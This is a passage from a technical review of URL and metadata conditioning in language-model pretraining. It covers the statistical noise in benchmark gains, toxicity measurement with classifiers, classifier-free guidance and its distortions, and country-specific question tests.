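Gao and colleagues used up to 1,000 questions per task. If a model answers half of them correctly, the standard error is about 1.6 points, or 2.2 on OpenBookQA's 500 questions. Almost all the changes in the five-shot table are smaller than this. Averaging over ten tasks reduces the standard error to about 0.5 points for each average and about 0.7 for the difference between two averages from unrelated sets of questions. By that measure, a gain of 0.5 points would be indistinguishable from noise.

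That calculation is too pessimistic, because the model answered the same questions with and without the URL. A hard question is hard in both conditions, so much of the noise cancels. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analysing the difference on each question instead of comparing two overall scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates that a controlled experiment can detect differences several times smaller by pairing the questions and averaging out the randomness in a model's answers. Multiple-choice scoring has no such randomness, because the software reads the probabilities directly.

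With paired questions, the standard error depends on how many answers change. Let $c$ be the share of questions on which adding the URL turns a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. For a small net gain, the standard error is approximately $\sqrt{c/n}$ on one task of $n$ questions and $\sqrt{c/10{,}000}$ for an average over ten tasks of 1,000 questions each. If the URL changes the result on 5% of questions, the standard error of that average is 0.22 points, and MeCo's gain is 2.3 times as large. If it changes 20%, the standard error is 0.45 points, and the gain is barely larger. Gao and colleagues published the scores but not the number of changed answers, so the ratio of the gain to its standard error could fall anywhere in this range.

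The claim that URLs help MeCo more than the standard model is even less certain. MeCo's gain is only 0.44 points larger, and that difference includes the noise in both gains. Even if only 5% of results changed in each model, its standard error would be about 0.3 points.

The agreement across tasks is some further evidence that URLs have an effect. If they had none, and each score that moved was equally likely to go up or down, at least seven of eight scores would rise about one time in 28. The EPFL test produced the same count with a different model and different URLs. Two such results are unlikely to be due to chance, although this count gives a rise of 0.1 the same weight as one of 1.8.

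The zero-shot result on CommonsenseQA stands out even without a paired analysis. The 6.2-point gain is 2.8 times the unpaired standard error, and the 7.3-point gap between the two sites is 3.3 times. On the other three tasks, every change is less than twice the standard error, so the evidence there is mainly that the changes go in the same direction.

These calculations account only for the choice of questions. Each Princeton result also rests on a single pretraining run, and scores on individual tasks can change considerably during training. The standard model's five-shot score on CommonsenseQA rose from 60.6 to 64.8 over the last tenth of training, three times the gain from quizsmart.com. Another MeCo model might respond more or less strongly to the same address. The choice of URL also adds variation, since the researchers tried one invented address per task and a different one might have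 done better or worse. Reported standard errors may also be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical language model evaluations understate them by 40 to 60%.

### Better knowledge or a clearer format

Adding a quiz site's URL to the prompt could help a model answer factual questions in two ways. It could lead the model to give more weight to sources whose writers know the subject, making the correct answer more likely relative to a popular wrong one. Or it could indicate what kind of text comes next, since a short correct answer usually follows a question on a quiz site, while a joke, an argument or another question may follow one elsewhere on the web. The second effect would not add to the model's knowledge, but it would let the test measure that knowledge more reliably.

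The two explanations lead to different predictions for prompts with worked examples. If a URL helps only by signaling the task format, it should add little to a prompt with five solved questions, which already show that format. The gains from adding a URL were smaller when the prompt included examples on all four tasks that Gao and colleagues tested with and without them.

| Task | Gain from www.factmonster.com, zero-shot | Gain from an invented quiz URL, five-shot |
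|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | +1.1 | −1.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | +6.2 | +1.4 |
| OpenBookQA | +4.0 | +0.4 |

The smaller gains with five examples favor the format explanation. However, the zero-shot test used a real site and the five-shot test used invented ones, so the gains could also have shrunk because the invented addresses were less effective. Testing factmonster.com with five examples would have separated the two causes.

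The MMLU results also suggest that the gains from URLs come from task format rather than better knowledge. MMLU draws most heavily on specialist knowledge, so a URL that brought out better knowledge should raise the score. MeCo's score stayed at 36.3, and the EPFL model's rose only from 32.8 to 32.9. However, random guessing among MMLU's four options gives 25%, so models of this size may have too little of the relevant knowledge for any URL to bring out.

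On two tasks, MeCo scored higher with the URL of a trivia site, factmonster.com, and no examples than with five examples and no URL. The scores were 52.4 versus 51.2 on OpenBookQA and 45.7 versus 44.1 on ARC-Challenge. If the URL and the examples helped only by showing the task format, the examples should have helped at least as much, since they show it directly. The differences are small enough to be noise, but they are a reason not to rule out an effect on knowledge.

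Another possibility is that the label in the EPFL tests helped simply by making the input look like most of the training data, in which nine out of ten documents had one. "Quality Score: 5" contains no information about the subject or the quiz format, yet it raised CommonsenseQA by 3.3 points while the average on the other eight tasks hardly changed. MeCo's message-board address partly tests this explanation, because it also made the input look like most of the training data, but the CommonsenseQA score fell by 1.1 points. A neutral address would have been a better control, since the message board's address could have lowered the score enough to hide a small benefit from the familiar format.

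A more direct test would put the address of a football quiz before science questions, keeping the format but changing the subject. The address would suggest short correct answers without pointing to writers who know science. If it worked as well as the address of a science quiz, format would be the main cause. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues tried this. Stating the format in an ordinary prompt could also separate the causes, and a later section covers comparisons of URLs with prompting.

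### Why these scores say little about truthful writing

Small models can do well on TruthfulQA, apparently the most relevant benchmark for factual accuracy, because they have not yet learned the popular falsehoods it targets. In the Princeton experiments, the standard model's TruthfulQA score fell from 39.1 after 16 billion tokens to 35.2 after 160 billion, while its average over all ten tasks rose from 48.7 to 55.7. The model trained only on text with URLs had the highest TruthfulQA score, 41.0, although it was the weakest of the four versions overall. MeCo's rise from 38.5 to 40.1 with the URL factcheckfun.com could therefore mean that the model favors the truth more often, or only that popular phrases have become less probable.

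Multiple-choice accuracy also records only which option the model ranks first. Suppose the model gives the correct answer, Canberra, a probability of 24% and Sydney 25%, with the rest spread over other words. The software marks the question wrong. If a URL raises Canberra to 26% and leaves Sydney at 25%, the software marks it right, even though a sampled answer would still be something other than Canberra about three times in four. Conversely, if Canberra already ranked first, a URL that raised it from 30% to 80% would make the written answers far more reliable without changing the benchmark score.

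The test also includes the right answer among the options. When the model writes freely, it has to produce that answer itself, and it can make errors that aren't among the test's wrong options. A paragraph may contain ten claims, any of which can be false. The benchmarks also give no credit for answering "I don't know", so they can't measure the confident guessing that a trivia-site URL may encourage.

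Neither research group measured the accuracy of free-form answers to the benchmark questions. Fan and colleagues considered doing so but decided that their 1.5-billion-parameter base models were too weak for a meaningful test.

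## Toxicity measured in sampled text

Toxicity is the only property Gao and colleagues measured in text their models generated freely. Prompting with en.wikipedia.org alone lowered the average toxicity score of both the standard model and the MeCo model, with a larger drop for MeCo. Because this prompt didn't specify a subject, the test can't show what effect the URL has when a user's prompt does.

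### The Princeton test

The researchers sampled 4,096 texts of 10 to 128 tokens. For ordinary sampling, they gave the model only the token that marks the start of a document. For URL steering, they gave it en.wikipedia.org, which is the most common address in their training collection (0.256% of documents) and therefore the one MeCo had the most opportunity to learn.

The text was sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. A temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one, so a value below one makes likely tokens even likelier. Top-p sampling keeps just enough of the most probable tokens to cover 90% of the probability and discards the rest. Both settings can magnify the effect of a URL. If the URL halves the odds of a rude word against a polite one at a temperature of one, it cuts them by a factor of $2^{1/0.7} \approx 2.7$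 at a temperature of 0.7. If the rude word also drops below the top-p cutoff, it can't occur.

The researchers gave each text a toxicity score between 0 and 1 using Detoxify, a classifier trained on nearly two million human-labeled comments, and then averaged the scores. They published the averages only in a bar chart whose axis is in thousandths. In their introduction, they describe the effect as a several-fold reduction in the likelihood of toxic text, but the chart plots the average score, and the share of texts that count as toxic need not fall by the same factor.

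In the standard model's training data, Wikipedia's address appeared only within web pages, where the surrounding text is probably more sober than average but can still be a forum post. For MeCo, the address was stronger evidence of sober text, so the probability account predicts the larger drop in toxicity that Gao and colleagues found. They measured that difference with one training run of each model.

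### What the average score leaves out

An average toxicity score of 0.005 could come from all 4,096 texts scoring 0.005, which would make the model harmless. It could also come from about 20 texts scoring close to 1 and the rest close to 0, in which case the model would produce something abusive about once in every 200 texts.

The second case would also make the comparison between models less certain. If the URL cut the number of abusive texts from 20 to 5, the drop would probably not be due to chance. But if it left 10 in the standard model and 5 in MeCo, that difference would be only 1.3 times its standard error. Without the distribution of scores, readers can't tell how strongly the chart supports the claim that the URL works better on MeCo.

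Recording the highest toxicity score among many samples is one way to capture rare, severe outputs. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) did this for five setups: GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3, and CTRL under two of its control codes. It scored the texts with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, and counted a score of at least 0.5 as toxic. Even without a prompt, the expected highest score passed 0.5 within 100 samples for all five setups, and 0.9 within 1,000 samples for most. The average over 4,096 samples can be low even if a few texts score that high.

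The classifiers also make mistakes, and they make more of them on machine-written text. Gehman and colleagues' own judgments agreed with Perspective API 88% of the time on 100 web documents, but 80% of the time on 100 texts from GPT-2. They also cite earlier findings that such classifiers rely heavily on swearwords and slurs, and overestimate toxicity in African American English and in harmless sentences such as "I'm a gay man".

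These errors could exaggerate how much a Wikipedia URL reduces toxicity. Wikipedia articles use edited standard English and rarely swear, so the URL could lower the score by removing slang or dialect that was never abusive. It could also lead the model to express contempt for a group in calm, scholarly prose, which a classifier that relies on rude words would tend to miss. Gao and colleagues used a version of Detoxify trained on data collected to study unintended bias. That may reduce the first problem, but they reported no human check of their samples.

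*BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) did include such a check for a different classifier. At least three crowd workers judged each of 152 texts, and the researchers kept the labels on which a majority agreed. The classifier caught 67% of the texts that people called toxic and wrongly flagged 11% of the others. The researchers had chosen texts with scores across the whole range, so these rates probably don't hold for ordinary output. In the full experiment, the classifier flagged less than 0.5% of all texts, which would be impossible if it wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones. The missed toxic texts are more worrying than the false alarms when a method is judged by how low its outputs score, because they make the method look more successful than it is.

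### CTRL's source codes with real prompts

*BOLD* and *RealToxicityPrompts* both tested CTRL's source codes by giving the model the beginning of a real sentence to continue.

Dhamala and colleagues took 23,679 sentence openings of six to nine words from English Wikipedia. The openings are about professions, actors, Americans of four ethnic backgrounds, religions and political ideologies. CTRL continued each opening under three codes: Wikipedia, Opinion (from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views) and Thought (from a Reddit forum for passing observations). Before scoring the text, the researchers replaced names and group terms with neutral placeholders so that the classifier would not react to them.

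Texts under the Opinion and Thought codes were toxic more often than texts under the Wikipedia code. The table gives the number of toxic texts for the two subject areas in which the researchers listed individual cases. It also gives negative regard, the share of texts that another classifier judged to present a person or group unfavorably.

| CTRL code | Toxic texts, religion (639 prompts) | Toxic texts, political ideology (1,984 prompts) | Negative regard, African American names | Negative regard, European American names |
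|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0 | 0 | 25.0% | 25.1% |
| Opinion | 3 | 1 | 34.1% | 33.2% |
| Thought | 3 | 2 | 32.0% | 31.8% |

Only nine texts were toxic, and if the three codes were equally likely to produce toxic text, all nine would fall under Opinion or Thought about one time in 38. The differences in regard are more informative because they rest on far more texts. CTRL's imitations of Wikipedia showed negative regard about twice as often as real Wikipedia sentences, where the rate was 13.8% for African Americans and 12.5% for European Americans.

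The prompts came from Wikipedia, so they matched the Wikipedia code and conflicted with the Opinion and Thought codes. They may have made the texts generated with those two codes more encyclopedic in tone, in which case the codes would differ more on neutral prompts.

*RealToxicityPrompts* had the opposite bias because it drew equal numbers of sentences from four bands of toxicity, which made abusive language much more common than on the web. Its 100,000 sentences came from OpenWebText, the collection that CTRL was trained on under its Links code. Gehman and colleagues used the first half of each sentence as a prompt, generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and recorded whether at least one was toxic.

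| CTRL code | At least one toxic text in 25, non-toxic prompts | At least one toxic text in 25, toxic prompts | Average worst score, non-toxic prompts | Average worst score, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 50% | 85% | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Wikipedia | 44% | 82% | 0.49 | 0.71 |

With so many prompts, chance can't explain a gap of six points, or even three, but the effect is small. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, these figures would mean that 2.7% of continuations were toxic under Links and 2.3% under Wikipedia. For toxic prompts, the same rough conversion gives 7.3% and 6.6%. These are reductions of roughly a tenth to a sixth, whereas Gao and colleagues describe a several-fold reduction for unprompted text.

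The difference between these two results could come from the models, the labels or the classifiers, but *RealToxicityPrompts* contains a cleaner comparison. When Gehman and colleagues sampled from the same models without prompts, CTRL under the Wikipedia code had a clearly lower expected worst score than all the others. Most of that advantage disappeared when they added prompts, even though the network, the classifier and the sampling method stayed the same.

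They found this surprising, and described CTRL under the Wikipedia code as a model trained only on Wikipedia. It is the same network as CTRL under Links, so its parameters also reflect the forums, reviews and web pages in the rest of its training data. For 1,225 prompts, each of the five setups, including CTRL under the Wikipedia code, produced at least one text with a toxicity score of 0.9. Many of these prompts were toxic, but others were innocuous and ended with an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of".

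### A change of topic or a change of manner

An encyclopedia's address could lower toxicity by changing what the model writes about, how it writes about a given subject, or both. If $u$ is the URL and $t$ a topic, the share of toxic texts is

$$\sum_t p(t \mid u)\; r(t, u),$$

where $p(t \mid u)$ is how often the model chooses the topic and $r(t,u)$ is how often its text on that topic is toxic. The URL can affect either factor.

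A URL can lower the toxicity of sampled text by changing the topics or by making texts on the same topics less toxic, and the two effects are hard to distinguish from an average score. For example, suppose a model writes half of its unprompted texts about quarrels and scandals, 2% of them toxic, and half about villages and beetles, 0.2% of them toxic, so 1.1% are toxic overall. If a URL reduces the texts about quarrels and scandals to a tenth of the total without changing the toxicity rate for either group, the toxic share drops to 0.38%. If the URL instead leaves the topics alone but cuts the toxicity rate for quarrels and scandals to 0.5%, the toxic share drops to 0.35%.

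When a user asks about a quarrel, the prompt sets the subject, so a URL that reduces toxicity only by steering the model toward safer topics would not help. The Princeton result is therefore good evidence that URLs can steer unprompted text, but weak evidence that they make answers to users' prompts less toxic.

*BOLD* gives some evidence that the codes change how CTRL writes about a subject, since regard scores differed between codes even though the prompts named the same people. But a name only loosely fixes the subject. Under the Wikipedia code, CTRL continued one person's name with an arrest for domestic violence and child endangerment, when it could have written about the person's career. A lower rate of negative regard may therefore reflect kinder language or a different choice of events.

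In *RealToxicityPrompts*, the Wikipedia code's advantage nearly disappeared when the model was given a prompt, for which there are two possible explanations. The code may have worked mainly by steering the model toward safe topics, which it could no longer do once the prompt set the topic. Or the prompt, being ordinary web text, may have been strong evidence that the text was not from Wikipedia, weakening the code's influence on both topic and style. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

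### Tests that would tell them apart

No published study appears to have tested URL steering with provocative prompts on a modern URL-conditioned model, or to have repeated the Princeton test on another one. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used provocative prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* to evaluate a different kind of steering, which alters a model's internal activations while it writes. With this method, models trained on toxic data offered a better trade-off between low toxicity and general ability. Something similar might hold for URL steering, because a model can learn how 4chan differs from Wikipedia only if its training data include enough of both. The Princeton models learned from filtered data, which may have contained less of that contrast.

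Fan and colleagues warn that models trained with metadata are easier to steer towards harmful or untruthful content as well as away from it. Gao and colleagues put boards.4chan.org before multiple-choice questions but used only Wikipedia's address in their toxicity test, so it is not known how much more toxic a URL like 4chan's would make sampled text.

To start separating topic from manner, one could assign a topic to every unprompted text, then reweight the texts generated with the URL so that their mix of topics matches that of the texts generated without one. Any remaining drop in toxicity would come from a change of manner or from a shift of topic within a category. For example, "politics" covers both sex scandals and electoral systems, and a URL could shift the model from one to the other. Narrower categories would reduce this problem but would require many more than 4,096 samples,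 because toxic texts are rare.

A more direct test would fix the subject with a prompt. Researchers would take neutral and provocative openings on the same subjects and have the standard model and MeCo continue each one many times under four conditions: no URL, en.wikipedia.org, boards.4chan.org, and an address with no particular reputation. People who could not see the URL would judge how toxic each continuation was and whether it stayed on the subject, and the researchers would report the worst samples as well as the average. If Wikipedia's address lowered toxicity among continuations on the same subject, and did so more in MeCo than in the standard model, metadata conditioning would have changed how the text was written.

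The openings would have to be about as common on Wikipedia as elsewhere, or the prompt would again be evidence for or against the URL. Researchers can estimate this for each opening by dividing the probability that MeCo assigns to it after en.wikipedia.org by the probability without a URL. A ratio near one means that the opening is little evidence of whether the text comes from Wikipedia. Openings with ratios far below one could form a separate set for measuring how quickly conflicting text weakens the URL's effect. None of this would require new pretraining, because Gao and colleagues have released their models.

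## Style and topic, and amplifying the URL's effect

Changing only the URL can change both the subject and the style of the generated text. Fan and colleagues prompted the URL-conditioned EPFL model with "Paris is known for" under the URLs of a medical news site, a newspaper and a discussion forum. They also amplified each URL's effect with guidance, so these samples probably show more steering than a URL alone would produce.

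| URL | Subject | Register | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| medicalxpress.com | "150 years of medical excellence" and a list of discoveries | Promotional, like a hospital brochure | Right about HIV, wrong about insulin and X-rays |
| nytimes.com | The city's size, beauty, wealth and age | A numbered list of very short sentences | Wrong that Paris is the largest city in Europe |
| reddit.com | Food, fashion, nightlife and film | Chatty, with a question to the reader | Mostly opinion, then a doubtful story about a community of actors called "REDdit" |

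The medical URL had the clearest effect on the topic. The other two texts both begin with "4 things" and say the usual things about Paris, so they differ mainly in register. Fan and colleagues describe the newspaper version as factual and formal, but "It's a very beautiful city" sounds more like a school exercise than a newspaper. In the forum version, the model seems to have copied a word from the URL into the story.

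None of the URLs made the text reliable. Medical sites often mention famous discoveries, and the model listed some but got locations wrong. Researchers at the Pasteur Institute in Paris did discover HIV, but insulin was discovered in Toronto and X-rays in Würzburg. Fan and colleagues published one text per URL and none without a URL, so it isn't clear how many of these errors the model would have made anyway.

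### How guidance works

For every possible next token, a language model computes a raw score called a logit. The software turns these scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Guidance computes the logits twice, with the URL and without it, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\ell_\gamma = \ell_{\text{without}} + \gamma\,(\ell_{\text{with}} - \ell_{\text{without}})$$

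The number $\gamma$ is the steering factor. The URL has no effect at 0, the formula gives ordinary URL steering at 1, and values above 1 amplify the URL's effect. Negative values push the text away from the URL.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens. Without the URL their logits are 2.0 and 2.5, and with it they are 3.0 and 2.5. The URL adds 1.0 to the first token's logit and leaves the second unchanged.

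| $\gamma$ | First token's logit | Second token's logit | Probability of the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.62 |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 0.97 |

In terms of probabilities, the same rule is

$$p_\gamma \propto p_{\text{without}} \left(\frac{p_{\text{with}}}{p_{\text{without}}}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

By Bayes' rule, the fraction measures how much a token raises the probability that the text came from that URL. Guidance therefore favors the tokens most distinctive of the site. The method comes from image generation, where early versions used a separate classifier to judge how well a picture matched its label. Later versions got the same information by comparing the generator's own predictions with and without the label. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues applied this to ordinary language models in *Stay on topic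 with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023), with the prompt in place of the label.

Guidance can also push a property beyond its level in any single source. In the earlier worked example, the encyclopedia's URL cut the toxic share from 1.62% to 0.17%, still above the encyclopedia's own 0.1%. If toxicity depended on a single choice between two tokens, a steering factor of 1.5 would lower it to about 0.06%.

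The formula for one token doesn't carry over exactly to whole texts, as *Cola2* (2026) points out. Each token affects the later ones, and at every step the software rescales the probabilities to sum to one, by an amount that depends on the text so far. A user therefore can't work out from $\gamma$ alone how strongly a paragraph will change.

### Extra computation and distorted probabilities

Guidance needs two forward passes for every token, which roughly doubles the computation. It doesn't require a second model, so parameter memory stays the same. Sanchez and colleagues compared guidance with using a model twice as large, which needs about the same computation. Across nine benchmarks, they found no significant difference on five, while guidance did better on two and the larger model did better on two. Even so, guidance is "not widely adopted" in running language models, according to *Guidance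 Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026).

Another drawback is that the probabilities no longer reflect the model's uncertainty. With $\gamma = 4$ in the example, the first token has a probability of 97%, although the model never gave it more than 62%. The guided probabilities still sum to one, but Fan and colleagues don't consider them "faithful", meaning they can't be trusted as a measure of uncertainty.

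*CaliBench* (2026) measured this distortion in dice-roll clips produced by the video generator Cosmos3-Super. At the default guidance strength of 6, the results differed from those of a fair die by a total variation distance of 0.28, meaning 28% of the probability would have to move to other faces to make the die fair. Weaker guidance could remove the bias completely, but fewer clips then showed a roll that could be scored.

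Fan and colleagues concluded that they could not use benchmarks based on answer probabilities to test guidance. This seems too strict, since a multiple-choice test only requires ranking the answers. Sanchez and colleagues ran such tests with a steering factor of 1.5 and usually obtained higher scores.

### Continuations judged by GPT-4o

Fan and colleagues instead had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade 64-token continuations of 50 health prompts and 50 history prompts. GPT-4o gave each continuation a single score from 1 to 10 for coherence, correctness, reasonableness and relevance. For the URL test, the researchers used medicalxpress.com for health and britannica.com, an encyclopedia, for history.

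They repeated the test with the topic and quality models from their benchmark tests, and in each case also gave the label to the standard model. The table shows average scores without a label, with one, and with guidance at $\gamma = 1.5$.

| Prompts | Label | Model trained with the label: none → label → guided | Standard model: none → label → guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | URL | 8.19 → 8.14 → 8.70 | 7.98 → 7.79 → 8.12 |
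| Health | Topic and format | 8.01 → 8.26 → 9.07 | 7.75 → 7.79 → 7.66 |
| Health | Quality score | 8.20 → 8.20 → 8.69 | 8.37 → 8.22 → 8.09 |
| History | URL | 5.70 → 5.80 → 6.73 | 4.88 → 5.60 → 6.45 |
| History | Topic and format | 5.35 → 5.23 → 7.15 | 5.19 → 5.95 → 6.04 |
| History | Quality score | 5.36 → 5.67 → 6.45 | 5.52 → 5.68 → 7.04 |

Without guidance, the URL made almost no difference to the URL-conditioned model's scores. Under the probability account, the likely reason is that the URL adds little to a prompt such as "Common causes of balance problems in older people include", which already points to a health page. The scores rose noticeably only with guidance, by 0.51 points on health and 1.03 on history.

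The standard model without a label should be in the same condition in all three comparisons, so the variation in its scores gives a rough idea of the noise. Its scores range from 7.75 to 8.37 on health and from 4.88 to 5.52 on history. The typical spread between repetitions is therefore about 0.3 points, and two scores could easily differ by 0.4 or 0.5 by chance. The URL's gain on health is barely larger than that, but its gain on history is more convincing.

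However, the standard model gained more on history than the URL-conditioned model did with the same URL and guidance, rising from 4.88 to 6.45. The history result therefore does not show that training with URLs makes a model easier to steer. The standard model's starting score was unusually low, but even from the average of its three unlabelled scores, 5.20, it would have gained 1.25 points. URL training had a clearer advantage on health, where the standard model gained only 0.14.

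Some of the improvement may not depend on the label's meaning. Guidance with "Quality Score: 5" raised the standard model's history score by 1.52 points, even though the label doesn't mention history and the model had never trained with quality labels. Guidance may help by making the output less random. In a separate experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model Falcon, Sanchez and colleagues found that guidance reduced the average entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, from 5.4 to 4.7. Less random text tends to be more coherent, which a judge would reward. Fan and colleagues could have tested this explanation by lowering the temperature without a label, or by guiding the model with an irrelevant URL.

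The scoring method has weaknesses too. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to assess medical accuracy but to use only information in the prompt and the continuation, so it is unclear whether it should check claims against outside knowledge. They also instructed it to ignore irrelevant material if the relevant part continued the prompt well. They chose 1.5 as the steering factor because it did well in a comparison of judge scores. If they used the same prompts for that comparison, the guided scores are probably a little too high.

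A single score also hides trade-offs between its parts. A text that gained two points for relevance but lost one for accuracy would still score higher overall. Castillo and colleagues avoided this in their steering tests by having a judge score the presence of the requested concept, instruction-following and fluency separately, each from 0 to 2. They did not include a separate score for factual accuracy, and adding one would be the most useful change for URL steering.

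### URLs compared with topic and format labels

Topic and format labels had the highest guided scores, 9.07 on health and 7.15 on history, compared with 8.70 and 6.73 for URLs. These differences of about 0.4 points are within the noise, but guidance also raised the labels' scores more, by 1.06 and 1.80 points. The topic model gained more than the standard model on both subjects, so these labels are better evidence than URLs that training with a label makes a model easier to steer.

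The labels come from *Organize the Web*, in which Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats. They had a large language model, Llama 3.1 405B, label a sample of pages, then trained two small classifiers to imitate its labeling. The topic is what a page is about, such as Health or History. The format covers its style, purpose and type of site, such as Knowledge Article, News Article or Personal Blog.

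Each of these labels appears in training far more often than most URLs. If the 576 combinations of topic and format were equally common, each would have accompanied about 156 million tokens in the EPFL training run. By contrast, Wettig and colleagues examined a web sample of 200 billion tokens and found 14.7 million domain names with 1,000 documents or fewer each, and only about 18,500 with more.

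The test also favored the topic labels in smaller ways. GPT-4o was instructed to give the top health score only to text that was "medically relevant", and the label named the topic directly. The topic label also had the same form as in training, whereas the URL model was trained with the full addresses of individual pages but tested with only a home page address.

Labels also let users change the topic and format separately. With the format fixed at Knowledge Article, the Paris prompt produced text about economic prosperity under Finance & Business and about universities under Education & Jobs. With the topic fixed at Entertainment, changing the format had subtler effects. The News Article version gave the dates of the composer Jules Massenet, while the Personal Blog version was more subjective and called the Swiss conductor Charles Dutoit one of the most famous French musicians. The Spam/Ads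 version promoted fairs at "Les Demoiselles d'Avignon", a painting by Picasso.

A URL sets topic and format together, so a user who supplies medicalxpress.com can't easily keep the tone of a medical news site while writing about something else. But a URL may identify a style that is too specific for a set of 24 format labels to capture. In the classifier experiments in *Beyond URLs*, models trained on URLs or on much finer topic and format descriptions were best for telling 13 newspaper writers apart. Fan and colleagues didn't test whether a user could reproduce a particular style by supplying a URL.

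### Strong guidance and false statements

A label that doesn't suit the prompt shows most clearly how guidance can make text fit the label at the expense of truth. Fan and colleagues used the labels "Fashion & Beauty" and "Personal Blog" with the opening "Julius Caesar was assassinated because". They published one continuation for each of five steering factors:

| $\gamma$ | Reason given for the assassination | What follows |
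|---|---|---|
| −2 | He had killed too many people and become too dangerous | A confused account of the senators and their motives |
| 0 | He was trying to become king | A false claim that he fled to Greece |
| 1 | His assassins feared for their power | Roman clothing, and an invented change in the dress code |
| 2 | "his taste in makeup" | The medicinal uses of makeup |
| 4 | "he wore too much jewelry" | Napoleon, Alexander the Great and royal jewelry |

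The model made mistakes even without the label, so guidance didn't cause all the false claims. At $\gamma = 1$, the model gave a reasonable explanation and then moved on to clothing. At $\gamma = 2$ and above, it wrote about fashion instead of explaining.

For example, suppose the text has reached "because of his", and the model gives "ambition" a probability of 40% with or without the fashion label, but gives "makeup" 0.1% without the label and 2% with it. Guidance raises this twentyfold increase to the power $\gamma$. "Ambition" is therefore 20 times as likely as "makeup" at $\gamma = 1$, the two words are equally likely at $\gamma = 2$, and "makeup" is 400 times as likely as "ambition" at $\gamma = 4$. Lowering the temperature couldn't have this effect, because it never changes which word is more likely.

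*Context Steering* (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) used the same arithmetic to amplify facts about the user of a chatbot, Llama 2, and found a milder version of the problem. A user who enjoyed comedies asked about *Blade Runner 2049*, a serious science fiction film. With moderate guidance, the chatbot explained that the film was not a comedy. At the strongest setting shown, it described humorous exchanges between the film's androids and called one actor's delivery "over-the-top and campy". In a study, 15 participants rated answers like these as more personalized when the guidance was stronger.

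He et al. also measured accuracy on a test of elementary science facts. Accuracy fell by at most 4.6% at a strength equivalent to $\gamma = 4$, but the added contexts, such as "I am a middle school teacher", were unrelated to the questions. A label that favors a particular wrong answer, as the fashion label did, could reduce accuracy more.

The best guidance strength depends on the task. In tests by Sanchez and colleagues, a small programming model solved 11.0% of problems on the first attempt without guidance, 11.8% at $\gamma = 1.1$ and 8.6% at $\gamma = 2$. For instructions about a chatbot's tone, people preferred the guided answers most often at $\gamma = 3$. From $\gamma = 4$ upwards, the answers became less relevant to the user's question.

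*Trusting Your Evidence* (2023) applied the same kind of contrast to a passage of evidence, so that the model would rely more on the passage than on what it learned in training. If the passage is correct, amplifying it can make an answer more accurate. A URL contains no such evidence, so amplifying it only makes the text more typical of the site.

One partial remedy is to block any token that has a very low probability given the label before applying guidance. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) added such a cut-off when using guidance to make chatbots follow their instructions. In the Caesar calculation, excluding words less than a tenth as likely as the top word would remove "makeup", which has a probability of 2%, compared with 40% for "ambition". The same rule might not catch the false claim about insulin in the Paris text, because "insulin" is a likely word on a medical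 site.

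## Experiments that compare URL steering with prompting and instruction tuning

A URL in the prompt can affect a standard model too. To measure what training with URLs adds, researchers have to test both a standard model and a URL-conditioned one, each with and without metadata in the prompt.

| | No metadata in the prompt | Metadata in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without metadata | $a$ | $b$ |
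| Trained with metadata | $c$ | $d$ |

Adding metadata to the prompt changes the standard model's result by $b-a$. This is an ordinary prompting effect, since the model had no special training. The same addition changes the other model's result by $d-c$, so the training contributes

$$(d-c)-(b-a).$$

In the five-shot benchmark test by Gao and colleagues, this contribution was about 0.4 points.

The Princeton tests didn't include a third condition in which the prompt contained a plain sentence such as "The following is an encyclopedia article", so the four results can't show whether a URL works better than words.

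### Questions whose answer depends on the country

Mukherjee and colleagues used the four conditions in their MAPLE study, with questions whose correct answers differ by country, such as which department publishes the census. For Sri Lanka, the correct answer is the Department of Census and Statistics, and the wrong options include India's census office. A model that can name both offices must still identify which one the user means.

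The test has 1,700 such questions, 100 for each of 17 countries. It pairs each question's country with a second country where the answer differs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the candidate questions, and an automatic search checked the answers against web sources. Three people reviewed a sample of 50 pairs and accepted 46 by majority vote. They rejected most of the other four because the answer did not really differ between the two countries.

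The researchers trained models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters from scratch on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news. For the metadata models, they put each article's URL, country and continent before its title and text. The standard models used the same data, architecture and training settings, but without these fields.

At test time, the software computes a score $s$ for each answer, which is its log-probability divided by its length in tokens. Let $t$ be the question's own country and $c$ the contrast country. The model switches correctly if

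$$s(\text{answer}_t \mid t) > s(\text{answer}_c \mid t) \quad\text{and}\quad s(\text{answer}_c \mid c) > s(\text{answer}_t \mid c).$$

The table shows the share of pairs with a correct switch, averaged over five orderings of the options.

| Model | Neither | Metadata in training only | Metadata in prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0% | 0% | 6.04% | 7.78% |
| 3 billion parameters | 0% | 0% | 21.36% | 24.13% |

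The zeros are true by construction. Without metadata, the prompts for the two countries are identical, so no model could change its answer.

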